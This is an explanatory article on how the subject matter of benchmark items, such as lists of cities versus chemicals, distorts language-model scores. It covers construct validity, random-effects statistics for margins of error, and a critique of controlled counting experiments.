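# How the subject matter of test questions changes the benchmark scores of language models

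## What a benchmark score is taken to mean, and how subject matter can distort it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to measure what it can do. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right. People read the score as a measure of an ability, such as doing arithmetic or writing software, and rarely care about the items themselves.

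Counting is about the simplest ability to test, but a model's score can still depend on what it counts. One question might list Lima, Oslo, Nairobi, Quito and Perth and ask how many cities there are. Another might list ethanol, toluene, urea, phenol and glycine and ask how many chemicals there are. The answer to both is five, and both can be found by adding one for each entry. Suppose a model gets 90% of the city lists right and 50% of the chemical lists, over several hundred lists of matching lengths. A gap of that size is realistic. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) found one of about 41 percentage points between the best and worst kinds of list in the most affected of four models. A benchmark of city lists would put the model's counting accuracy at 90%, and a benchmark of chemical lists would put it at 50%. An even mix would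 give 70%, which is not the model's accuracy on either kind of list.

An item's semantic content is what it is about (its entities, its topic, and their associations in the world). Items with the same kind of semantic content form a content category, such as cities or chemicals. A content effect is a change in performance caused by changing an item's semantic content while keeping its structure and the correct procedure for answering it the same.

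### What makes a score valid

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they can't observe a person's numeracy directly either and have to infer it from the person's answers. In psychology, a construct is the ability or property that a test's designers want to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) explains validity as a property of the meaning that people give a score, not of the test itself. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies for education research, psychology and measurement publish jointly, takes the same position and rejects the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test". One set of items can therefore support one claim but not another. The claim "the model got 70% of these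 lists right" needs almost no defence, but "the model counts correctly 70% of the time" needs a good deal, because it covers lists that nobody has tried.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied this thinking to language models in a review of 445 benchmarks. They describe a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for a "phenomenon", their word for the construct. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the scoring rule is an exact match with the correct answer. Word problems have to be about something, so the questions include subject matter as well as reasoning.

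Evidence for construct validity comes in several kinds. The table lists the main ones, with a counting benchmark as the example.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | For a counting benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of the construct? | Counting the entries in a list plainly looks like counting |
| Content | Do the items cover every important part of the construct? | The lists vary in length and in what they contain |
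| Ecological | Does the task resemble the settings where the ability matters? | Some lists look like stock records or order forms |
| Criterion (predictive, if the outcome comes later) | Do scores go with an outside outcome that matters? | High scorers make fewer errors when a firm has them count real orders |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same construct? | Models that count cities well also count chemicals well |
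| Discriminant | Do scores stay apart from measures of other constructs? | Scores on chemical lists do not simply follow scores on a chemistry exam |

Messick objected to treating these kinds of validity as separate and interchangeable, as if a test developer could pick whichever was convenient. They are all evidence for a single judgement about what the score means. A counting benchmark has excellent face validity, but that does not make up for a failure in the last row of the table.

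Messick named two general threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow to cover important parts of the construct. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, which is differences in score caused by something other than the construct. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, one of the three publishers of the *Standards*, describes the sources of this variance as extraneous factors that distort the meaning of scores.

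Messick counts "excess reliable variance" as part of the second threat. Because this variance is reliable, lengthening a benchmark does not remove it. Random error shrinks as a benchmark grows, because lucky and unlucky answers cancel out. But a penalty on chemical lists will persist if another thousand lists with the same mix of subjects are added, and the misleading score will only become more precise.

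Irrelevant variance can also push a score in either direction. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires too much reading, so poor readers who know the subject score too low. The examples of irrelevant easiness are a comprehension passage that some readers already know well and a musical sight-reading exercise that uses a piece the performer has already practiced. Language models have read an enormous amount, so irrelevant easiness deserves at least as much suspicion as irrelevant difficulty. If a counting item listed the fifty US states, a model could answer "50" from memory without counting. Scores of 90% on cities and 50% on chemicals are therefore not enough to determine whether the chemicals lower the score or the cities raise it, though both probably happen to some extent.

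### Three ways to change an item

Finding a content effect requires changing only what an item is about, which is harder than it sounds. One starting point is the question "How many cities are in this list?", followed by the five names above.

Rewording changes an item's phrasing but keeps its meaning. For example, the question could become "Count the cities below and give the total", followed by the same five names. Content substitution changes the item's subject but keeps its structure, so the five cities become five chemicals and the question asks about chemicals. A change in structural difficulty makes the item's form harder or easier, regardless of its subject. Examples include listing fifty cities instead of five, or asking for the number of cities in the first list minus the number in a second.

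When a model scores lower on a new benchmark than on an old one, the subject matter, sentence length and number of steps have often all changed at once. For example, a new mathematics test might have problems about enzyme kinetics instead of shopping, with longer sentences and one more step on average. A model may do worse on it because of the biochemistry, the longer sentences or the extra step, and the total score doesn't show which.

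Even a careful substitution of one subject for another can change a question's structure. Language models read text in tokens, which are chunks ranging from a character or two up to a whole word. "Oslo" is short and common, but a model will probably have to read "polytetrafluoroethylene" as several tokens. A list of five chemicals can therefore contain more text to process than a list of five cities. Ríos-García and colleagues count list length, token count and formatting as structural properties, and only the category of the listed items as semantic. By that standard, an experimenter who swaps cities for chemicals also has to equalize the token counts, or show separately that they do not explain the gap in scores.

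### Harder in what sense?

An item's observed difficulty is the share of attempts that get it wrong, whatever the cause. Its structural difficulty is the difficulty that comes from its form. A content effect is a difference in observed difficulty between items of equal structural difficulty. The lower score on the chemical lists can therefore be attributed to content rather than structural difficulty, but not to content rather than observed difficulty, because a lower score is the same thing as higher observed difficulty. For the same reason, saying that the chemical items are harder only repeats the result and doesn't explain it.

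Messick (1994), in *Standards-Based Score Interpretation*, made a related distinction about the performance standards that educators set. Higher standards should reflect more of the construct's own complexity rather than difficulty from other sources. For example, a list of fifty cities is a fair way to make a counting test harder, but a list of five obscure solvents is not, because the added difficulty comes from the unfamiliar names rather than the counting.

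People can also find one problem much harder than another with the same structure. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and, in its small version, three disks of different sizes. The solver moves one disk at a time to get from a starting arrangement to a final one, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) gave people a range of disguised versions of the puzzle. Two of the disguises in this line of research involve monsters. In the "move" version, three monsters pass globes of different sizes to one another. A monster with two globes may pass only the larger, and no globe may go to a monster that already has a larger one. The monsters are the pegs and the globes are the disks, with the sizes reversed. In the "change" version, each monster keeps its globe and changes the globe's size, under rules that match those of the move version one for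 one. Here the monsters are the disks, and the three possible sizes are the pegs.

All these puzzles have the same map of positions and legal moves, and so the same shortest solution. Yet *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) reports that the hardest version took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the plain puzzle with disks and pegs. In earlier experiments by Hayes and Simon, the change version took about twice as long as the move version.

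The map cannot explain the differences, because every version shares it. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute them to the load on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. To check a move in the move version, a solver compares globes that are already there. In the change version, the solver must first imagine a globe at its new size and keep that image in mind while comparing. People spent most of their time making slow, wandering moves that left them as far from the goal as when they began. Once they had mastered the rules, they reached the solution quickly, at much the same speed in every version. So almost all the extra time went on learning and applying the rules rather than on the final run of moves.

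This study is excellent evidence that problems with the same structure can differ in observed difficulty, so two mathematically identical benchmark items can take different amounts of work to solve. It is weaker evidence about subject matter in the narrow sense, because the change version replaces pegs with monsters and also replaces moving an object with changing its size, which is a different operation to picture. Swapping cities for chemicals in a list is a much purer substitution. The medium also affects difficulty. In an experiment from *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could manipulate the change version directly on a computer solved it in half the time of people working with paper and pencil.

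### When a content effect is a defect

A content effect threatens validity when the construct being measured does not include knowledge of the content. If a model does well in history and badly in chemistry on a test of general knowledge, the gap is a valid result, because the test is meant to measure knowledge of such subjects. The same gap in a counting test is a defect, because counting does not include knowledge of chemistry.

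Ríos-García and colleagues offer a more radical reading of the counting case. They argue that language models approximate a counting procedure rather than carry one out, and that the quality of the approximation depends on what is on the list. On this view, the model has no single counting ability for the chemicals to hide. It calls for a different description of the model, whereas the first reading calls for a cleaner test. Under either reading, one overall percentage is a poor basis for claiming that the model "can count".

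Many constructs fall in between, and Messick called the matter "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had defined a broader construct, "mathematical power", that includes both. Relevance also depends on the test's purpose. If an employer only wants to predict performance in a job that needs reading as well as subject knowledge, the test's reading demands are relevant. Similarly, a chemical supplier choosing a model to check its inventory should care a lot about the chemical lists and very little about the cities.

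Bean and colleagues recommend that when a benchmark requires world knowledge it is not supposed to measure, that knowledge should be tested directly and the scores adjusted, so that a model does not lose marks for reasoning when it only lacked a fact. For the counting test, this could mean first asking the model to identify the separate chemicals in a list. The advice is sensible, but the adjustment assumes that knowledge and reasoning can be clearly separated. For example, a model might recognize every chemical on its own and still lose track when counting a list of thirty.

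Subject matter can undermine the claim made for a benchmark in three ways:

1. Irrelevant content moves the score, as when a counting score depends on whether the lists contain cities or chemicals.
2. The benchmark samples too few kinds of content, as when every list in it is a list of cities.
3. The claim reaches beyond the content tested, as when a result on cities and chemicals becomes a statement about counting in general.

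The second problem can hide the first. A benchmark made only of city lists has just one category, so it has no gap between categories and its scores will look steady.

Knowledge tests avoid the first problem but not the others. MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). If one model scored 60% in law and 40% in chemistry, and another scored the reverse, they would tie at 50% with the subjects weighted equally. A simple average over all 2,066 questions would instead put the first model ahead, 57% to 43%. That might be acceptable if the score were presented as "knowledge of these subjects, in these proportions". The MMLU paper described the test, fairly modestly, as measuring knowledge that a model acquires during its main training, but the paper for its successor, MMLU-Pro,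 described benchmarks of this type as measures of "general intelligence". MMLU's questions had not changed in between, and general intelligence provides no reason to weight law nearly six times as heavily as chemistry.

Subject matter can distort benchmark results even when people use them only to rank models. Sühr and colleagues accept that rankings often stay the same when the test items change, even when the percentages do not, at least among models with the same training data. If chemical lists lowered every model's score by 40 points, the order would not change. But relying on rankings more generally requires something close to a property that psychologists call measurement invariance, F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y). This means that among test-takers at the same true level y of the construct ξ, the distribution of scores X is the same whichever group g they belong to. Models trained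 on different material are unlikely to satisfy it. A model that has seen a great deal of chemistry may lose little on the chemical lists while another that counts equally well loses 40 points, and which of them ranks higher then depends on the choice of lists.

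## The statistics of generalizing from some test items to others

A ranking of models can depend on which subjects a benchmark includes, so the choice of subjects is a source of error in a score, as is luck in a model's individual answers. The margin of error that evaluators usually report with a score accounts for the choice of individual questions but not for the choice of subjects. In a benchmark with only a few subjects, the choice of subjects can easily cause the larger error.

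### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments with words. Herbert Clark named it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973 and illustrated it with a thought experiment that Coleman had proposed in 1964. Ball, Chen and Herley retell it in *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024). Two experimenters want to know whether people do better at some task, such as spelling, with nouns or with verbs. There is actually no difference. The first experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. The second picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each could repeat the experiment with the same words and new participants and get the same result.

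Both experimenters did their arithmetic correctly. Suppose that spelling accuracy varies from word to word with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that each experimenter picks 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The choice of words alone then gives the difference between the two averages a standard deviation of 15 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 4.7 points. With enough participants, the error from the choice of people can fall below one point, so a five-point gap that comes only from the choice of words looks like overwhelming evidence of a real difference. Recruiting more people measures the gap between those particular words more precisely, but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of words.

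A factor is a fixed effect when the researcher wants to make a claim about its particular conditions, such as nouns and verbs. It is a random effect when its conditions are a sample from a larger population, so another draw would have produced different ones. The individual words are such a sample, and the fallacy is to analyze them as if they were the whole language. The same factor can be fixed for one claim and random for another. An evaluator can treat cities and chemicals as fixed if the claim is only about those categories, but not if it is about counting in general.

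In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, two of the tests they examined gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Psychologists were still slow to react. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the problem as pervasive and largely ignored. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni criticizes researchers for routinely treating participants as random but seldom doing so for stimuli or tasks.

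Ball and colleagues found that GPT-4's counting accuracy changed with the things in the list, and they apply the same criticism to language models. They point out that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound if anything besides the sampling of lists affects the score.

### A statistical model with a term for content

Statisticians deal with several sources of variation at once by fitting a mixed-effects model, which combines fixed and random effects in one equation. For right-or-wrong answers the natural choice is a logistic version:

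log(p / (1 − p)) = β + M + C + D + I

Here p is the probability that a particular language model answers a particular item correctly. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which 0 means 50%, 0.4 means about 60% and 2.2 means about 90%. This scale keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. The average level, β, is fixed. The other four terms are random, each with a mean of zero and its own variance.

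| Term | What it stands for | What a large variance means |
|---|---|---|
| M (model) | How good this language model is across all content | The language models differ in overall ability |
| C (category) | How easy this content category is for every model | Some subjects are easier for all the models |
| D (model by category) | This model's extra advantage or handicap in this category | Different models struggle with different subjects |
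| I (item) | How easy this item is compared with others in its category | Items on the same subject differ a lot |

Suppose a fairly strong model (M = 0.5) has to count the chemicals in a slightly easy list (I = 0.2). Chemicals are hard for all models (C = −0.8) and unusually hard for this one (D = −0.4). With β at 0, the sum is −0.5, which gives a 38% chance of a correct answer. Without this model's particular difficulty with chemicals (D = 0), the chance would be about 48%.

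The software estimates the variances from the whole table of answers instead of fitting a separate number for each combination. For example, *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of how language models perform across languages, covers 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. This gives hundreds of pairings, and separate fixed terms for all of them would mostly fit noise. Even with random terms, if each model answers each item only once, nobody can separate a model's particular difficulty with an item from chance.

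C also includes the effect of any difference in list length or token count between the categories, so a large variance for C doesn't prove that content affects scores. An evaluator who hasn't matched the lists can add a fixed term for list length or token count.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, added such a term when they reanalyzed GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had made by changing the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that models did consistently worse on the new versions, and took this as a sign that the models lack genuine reasoning. But the 50 variants of each question share much of its difficulty, so the 5,000 problems are far from independent. With a random term for each question, only 8 of the 20 open-weight models that Długosz and colleagues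 retested showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers on average, and adding a term for number size left only four of those eight changes significant. Models without a significant change may still have been affected, since a real drop of a few points is easy to miss with only 100 original questions.

### How large a gap chance produces

The semantic gap is a model's accuracy on its best content category minus its accuracy on its worst. It is above zero even when content has no effect on accuracy.

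Suppose that a model counts lists in six categories, with 80 lists in each, and that its true accuracy is 50% in every category. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual standard error for a score on right-or-wrong items, √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of items. The standard error is the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. For one category it is

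√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) = 0.0559, or 5.59 points.

The six observed scores scatter around 50% by about that much, and the semantic gap picks out the two most extreme. Among six independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest exceeds the lowest by 2.53 standard deviations on average, and by more than 4.03 only 5% of the time. Therefore:

- Expected gap from chance alone: 2.53 × 5.59 = 14.1 points.
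- Gap needed for significance at the 5% level: 4.03 × 5.59 = 22.5 points, or about 23.

Analysts can mistakenly compare the best category with the worst as if they had chosen that pair in advance. The threshold would then be 1.96 × √2 × 5.59, or 15.5 points. Six identical categories would produce a larger gap about 37% of the time, because picking the most extreme of the 15 possible pairs amounts to testing them all. The software library *evalci* (2026) avoids the same mistake in comparisons between language models by correcting for every pair, including any the user may not report.

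The chance gap grows with the number of categories and shrinks as each one gets more items. Twenty categories of 80 items would have an expected gap of about 21 points, while six categories of 320 items would have one of about 7. A semantic gap is therefore hard to interpret without both numbers, and gaps from differently sized studies aren't directly comparable. (A gap of 41 points, like the one in the counting experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues, would be far beyond chance in the six-category example.)

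Repeated answers to the same question reduce the standard error less than answers to new questions do. Ten answers to each of 80 lists make 800 answers, and putting n = 800 into the formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which is too low because there are still only 80 lists. In a case Miller works through, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items, ten answers per item would bring the standard error down only to 3.5 points, about twice as large.

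Matching the items is a better way to gain precision. Miller recommends that evaluators comparing two models on the same questions analyze the difference in scores on each question, because the shared difficulty cancels out. The same method applies to one model tested on matched lists of cities and chemicals. If scores on the matched lists correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two categories falls from 7.9 points to 5.6.

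### When the categories are a sample too

The first example treated the six categories as fixed. Now suppose instead that they are a random draw from a large population of categories, in which true accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The evaluator wants the overall average for that population. The usual formula, applied to all 480 items, gives √(0.25/480) = 0.0228, or 2.3 points. The correct calculation has two parts:

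- Variance from the choice of categories: 0.10² / 6 = 0.00167.
- Variance from items and answers within categories: 0.24 / 480 = 0.00050.

The second line has 0.24 because 0.01 of the total variance of 0.25 now lies between categories. The sum is 0.00217, and its square root is 0.0466, or about 4.7 points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about ±9 points, not ±4.5.

With a million lists in each of the six categories, the standard error would still be 10/√6, or 4.1 points. Spreading the original 480 lists over 48 categories, ten in each, would reduce it to 2.7 points.

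Rankings have a similar ceiling. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, proved this for tests of AI agents, in which a model works through software that gives it tools. They define reliability as the share of variance in the scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Replacing their benchmarks with content categories, and leaving the software aside, the reliability with unlimited items is

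σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_D / k)

where σ²_M and σ²_D are the variances of the model and model-by-category terms, and k is the number of categories. The C term is missing because it leaves the order of the models unchanged. If σ²_M is 0.25 and σ²_D is 0.30, the reliability can't exceed 0.45 with one category or 0.83 with six. In the agent data, Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

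The right standard error depends on the claim, and official guidance now recommends that evaluators state which claim they are making. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact items in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them. In the second example, an evaluator could also make a third, wider claim about new categories.

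| Claim about the 50% score | What a repeat of the test could change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 480 lists | The model's answers | 1.9 points |
| Accuracy on new lists from the same six categories | The answers and the lists | 2.2 points |
| Accuracy across the population of categories | The answers, the lists and the categories | 4.7 points |

The first figure assumes one answer per list and uses Miller's assumption that item difficulty is evenly spread. The usual formula gives 2.3 points, which is too wide for the first claim, about right for the second and much too narrow for the third.

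Keller and colleagues applied mixed-effects models to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, and obtained narrower valid margins of error for generalized accuracy than simple averaging gives. The method also revealed patterns that can't be seen in averages. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, the language models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. But their performance varied more from question to question on the table problems, and they were less consistent on the logic problems when given the same question again. The analysis also found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science, were harder for the language models than the physics and biology questions. This is a difference in observed difficulty, since the questions had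 not been matched for structure.

### Clustered standard errors and hierarchical Bayesian models

An evaluator who doesn't want to fit a full mixed-effects model can correct the ordinary standard error for clustering. A cluster is a group of items that tend to succeed or fail together, such as questions about one passage or lists from one category. The formula that Miller recommends is

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

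where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same cluster. If both items in a pair score above average, or both below, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If items in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction disappears. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large.

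A shortcut from survey research gives a check on the second example. Clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is now the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between items in a cluster. In the example ρ is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04, so the factor is 1 + 0.04 × 79 = 4.16. The standard error grows by the square root of that, 2.04, and 2.04 × 2.28 is again about 4.7 points.

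The clustered formula needs far more clusters than six categories provide. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50, below which clustered standard errors tend to be too small.

Hierarchical Bayesian models are the main alternative for small tests. They use an equation like the mixed-effects one above and add a prior for each unknown, which describes the values that seem plausible before seeing the data. The result is a range of values that remain plausible afterward. These models also pull each category's estimate toward the overall average, which is called partial pooling. Suppose a category scores 70% when the overall average is 50% and the true spread between categories is 10 points. With 80 items, the estimate moves to about 65%. With only ten, it moves to about 56%, because ten items are weak evidence that the category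 is that easy. Partial pooling therefore moderates the extreme scores that inflate the gap between the best and worst categories.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has built its own software for this, called *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It is designed for nested data (answers within items, items within subdomains, subdomains within domains) and for expensive evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Its developers argue that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything together.

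Simulations support the Bayesian approach for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) generated clustered test results with a known true accuracy and counted how often each method's interval contained it. In small datasets, intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy less often than their stated rate, while those from a Bayesian model with clusters achieved that rate. The comparison somewhat favored the Bayesian model, since the simulated data followed the distributions it assumed. But when Bowyer and colleagues varied those distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

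Still, no prior can make up for having only six categories. Even if an evaluator knew the accuracy in each category exactly, an observed standard deviation of 10 points across the six would be compatible with a true value from about 6 to 25 points. The estimate then depends heavily on the prior, so the evaluator should show how it changes under a different one.

### Categories chosen by hand

Every calculation above for new categories assumes that the tested categories were drawn at random from the population. In practice, evaluators pick categories such as cities, chemicals or phone numbers because they can easily generate lists with known answers, or because they suspect that models will do poorly on one of them. Including too many difficult categories will make average accuracy look too low, and using convenient, familiar ones will probably make it look too high. The 4.7 points doesn't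 account for either error, and evaluators can't tell from the scores alone which one has occurred.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes a similar complaint about psychology. It argues that papers on choosing stimuli have called for dozens or even hundreds of them but said little about how to choose them, and have implicitly assumed that any set is a random or representative sample. Hardy and colleagues caution that their results extend to tasks that resemble those in the benchmarks, and don't establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses.

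No formula can justify a claim about how well a model counts untested kinds of things, because nobody has a list of every kind of content to sample from. Such a claim needs other support, such as evidence about why the tested categories differ. Lists often exist for narrower populations. For example, a chemical supplier could draw 50 product types at random from its order records and test a model on those. The resulting margin of error would apply to the products in those records, but not to a hospital's drug inventory.

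## Controlled experiments on counting

Counting suits controlled experiments because a computer can generate any number of lists with known answers. The experiments so far leave little doubt that a model's accuracy depends on what is in the list. It is much less clear whether the meaning of the entries affects accuracy, because replacing city names with chemical names also changes the length, spelling and punctuation of the text.

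### Mangoes and airedales

Ball and colleagues ran an early controlled counting experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each prompt contained a list that repeated two words in random order and asked how many times one of them appeared, such as "mango" in a list of "mango" and "peach". They then changed the pair of words, the proportion of mangoes or the wording of the question. They tested 500 lists for each condition and list length.

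| List length | Mango/peach | Airedale/aspidistra | Mango/peach, about 70% mangoes | Mango/peach, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

On lists of 20 words, replacing the two fruits with a dog breed and a houseplant lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 29.6%. With 500 lists in each condition, the difference is far too large to be chance. On lists of 10 words, the replacement had no significant effect. Rewording the question had a larger effect than replacing the fruits, raising accuracy on lists of 20 to 76.2%. But the reworded question also came after the list instead of before it, so the change in position may account for much of the improvement.

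The accuracy gap between the word pairs is largest at length 20, at 18.6 points, partly because the scores at that length left the most room for a difference. At length 30, GPT-4 got only 12.4% of the mango lists right, so its accuracy on the airedale lists could be at most 12.4 points lower, and it was 5 points lower. On the log-odds scale, the gap shrank much less, from 0.79 at length 20 to 0.57 at length 30.

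This experiment doesn't show what made the airedales harder. "Airedale" and "aspidistra" are rarer words than "mango" and "peach", they probably take more tokens, and both begin with "a". Two pairs of words are also a tiny sample, so generalizing from them to fruits and dogs would be an example of the fixed-effect fallacy that Ball and colleagues warned about.

The direction of such effects is also hard to guess. Attaching a person's name to each number in a list of 21 cut GPT-4's accuracy at sorting from 88% to 15%, but raised its accuracy at finding the median from 36% to 66%.

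### Six categories and four models

Ríos-García and colleagues designed their benchmark, WhatCounts, to remove as many of these complications as possible. Each list contains items from one of six categories: addresses, chemicals, cities, people's full names, phone numbers, or symbols such as emojis. The lists have no duplicates and no items that shouldn't be counted. Vertical bars separate the items, and a short question such as "How many cities are above?" follows each list.

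The entries are less familiar than the category names suggest. The cities come from a database of places with more than 1,000 inhabitants, so most are probably obscure towns. The chemicals have systematic names, which spell out the structure of a molecule in syllables, numbers and brackets. These names average 41 tokens, compared with about 3 for a city. Software generated the fictitious addresses, names and phone numbers, using formats from seven countries.

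The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. They chose list lengths at random within several ranges because models that miscount tend to answer with round numbers. More than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten.

The semantic gap, introduced to summarize the results, is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the categories. The formula is max Acc(m, e) − min Acc(m, e), where Acc(m, e) is the share of lists in category e that model m counts exactly right.

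The table shows the gap in the original test and in two of the controls. Ríos-García and colleagues report each control's gap and its change from the original, so subtracting the change from the control's gap gives the original figure.

| Model | Original gap | Question names the separator | Tags around each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.25 points | 40.0 | 41.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.75 | 23.75 | 25.0 |
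| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.75 | 8.75 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, frontier models vary by "over 40%". Only one of the four models varies that much, and Kimi K2's gap is less than a sixth as large.

All twelve figures are multiples of 1/80, so each category almost certainly had 80 lists. This fits the description of the test as 20 lists in each of four length ranges, although the paper gives the limits of only three (7 to 17, 85 to 115 and 550 to 650 entries).

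If a model's true accuracy were 50% in each of six categories of 80 lists, the gap between its highest and lowest category scores would exceed about 23 points by chance only 5% of the time. By that standard, o3's gap is clearly real, Claude's barely exceeds the threshold, and the other two could easily be due to chance.

That standard is probably too strict, because accuracy depends heavily on list length. Lists that a model almost always or almost never gets right add little random variation. If only the 20 lists in one length range were uncertain, with even odds on each, the 5% threshold would fall to about 11 points. DeepSeek's gap would then exceed the threshold, but Kimi's still wouldn't.

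The gaps for o3 and Claude also barely change across the three columns, so they are unlikely to come from lucky answers. They could still come from an unlucky draw of lists, because the researchers fixed the seed of the random number generator and the models were probably given the same entries each time.

### What the controls rule out

To test whether the gap arises because chemical names are longer, Ríos-García and colleagues built lists with roughly equal token counts (about 100, 1,000 or 10,000). The gap hardly changed for o3, grew for the other three models, and exceeded 25 points for all four. The researchers concluded that token counts can't explain the gap.

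This control is flawed because lists with equal token counts have very different numbers of entries. At the average name lengths, and ignoring separators, 1,000 tokens hold about 24 chemicals or 300 cities. A list of 100 tokens holds two or three chemicals, which any of these models should be able to count, or about 30 cities. That difference in the number of entries should produce a larger gap. The control does show that the total amount of text isn't the only factor, but it leaves open whether text and number of entries together produce the gap. To settle that, the experimenters would have to match both, for example by pairing long city names with short chemical names.

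A simpler check named the separator in the question ("How many cities separated by '|' are above?"). This also removed a possible ambiguity in the symbols category, since a pipe is itself a symbol. The gaps for o3 and Claude hardly changed, so confusion about the separator doesn't explain them.

To test whether models could recognize where one entry ends and the next begins, Ríos-García and colleagues asked them to return each list with XML tags (labels in angle brackets) around every entry. All the models except o3 tagged entries much better than they counted them, and the differences between categories shrank but did not disappear. The researchers inferred that models mainly struggle to add up the entries. But tagging is also an easier task, because the model can handle one entry at a time without keeping a running total.

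The output limit may also have affected the tagging scores. The settings limited Kimi K2 to 16,000 tokens of output, but 600 chemicals at 41 tokens each take about 25,000 tokens before any tags. Kimi K2 therefore probably couldn't have returned the longest chemical lists, however well it recognized the entries.

In the most informative control, the researchers supplied the tags themselves and asked the models to count. This made every boundary explicit without changing the entries or list lengths. The gaps for o3 and Claude did not change, so unclear boundaries don't explain them. DeepSeek's gap fell from 11 lists out of 80 to 2, and a gap of 2 is well within chance. Unclear boundaries may therefore have caused most of DeepSeek's original gap.

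The researchers also tried to remove meaning directly by shuffling the tokens inside each entry. They left out Claude because its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, isn't public. Accuracy changed substantially, especially for the strongest model, which they took as evidence that meaning affects counting. However, a scrambled chemical name doesn't name a chemical, so the question "How many chemicals are above?" no longer has an obvious answer. Shuffling also produces strings that are rarer and more oddly spelled than the originals.

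A second version of the shuffling test named the separator, which made the question answerable again, and the results differed little from those for ordinary lists. The researchers suggest in their appendix that models learn the distribution of the tokens rather than their meaning. This is hard to reconcile with their title's claim that semantic content determines performance, and it deserves more weight than the drop in the first version.

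Finally, they varied how much o3 reasoned before answering. More reasoning barely changed its accuracy, and the gap between categories tended to grow. This suggests that more reasoning doesn't remove the gap, but it is only weak evidence that reasoning widens it, because with 80 lists per category, even a ten-point change in the gap could be due to chance.

### Further training and a Python tool

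Ríos-García and colleagues then asked whether training on material unrelated to counting changes which categories are difficult for a model. They tested Tulu-2-13B, a small open model, and six versions of it that other researchers had trained further, each on 60,000 examples from one of three datasets, using one of two training methods.

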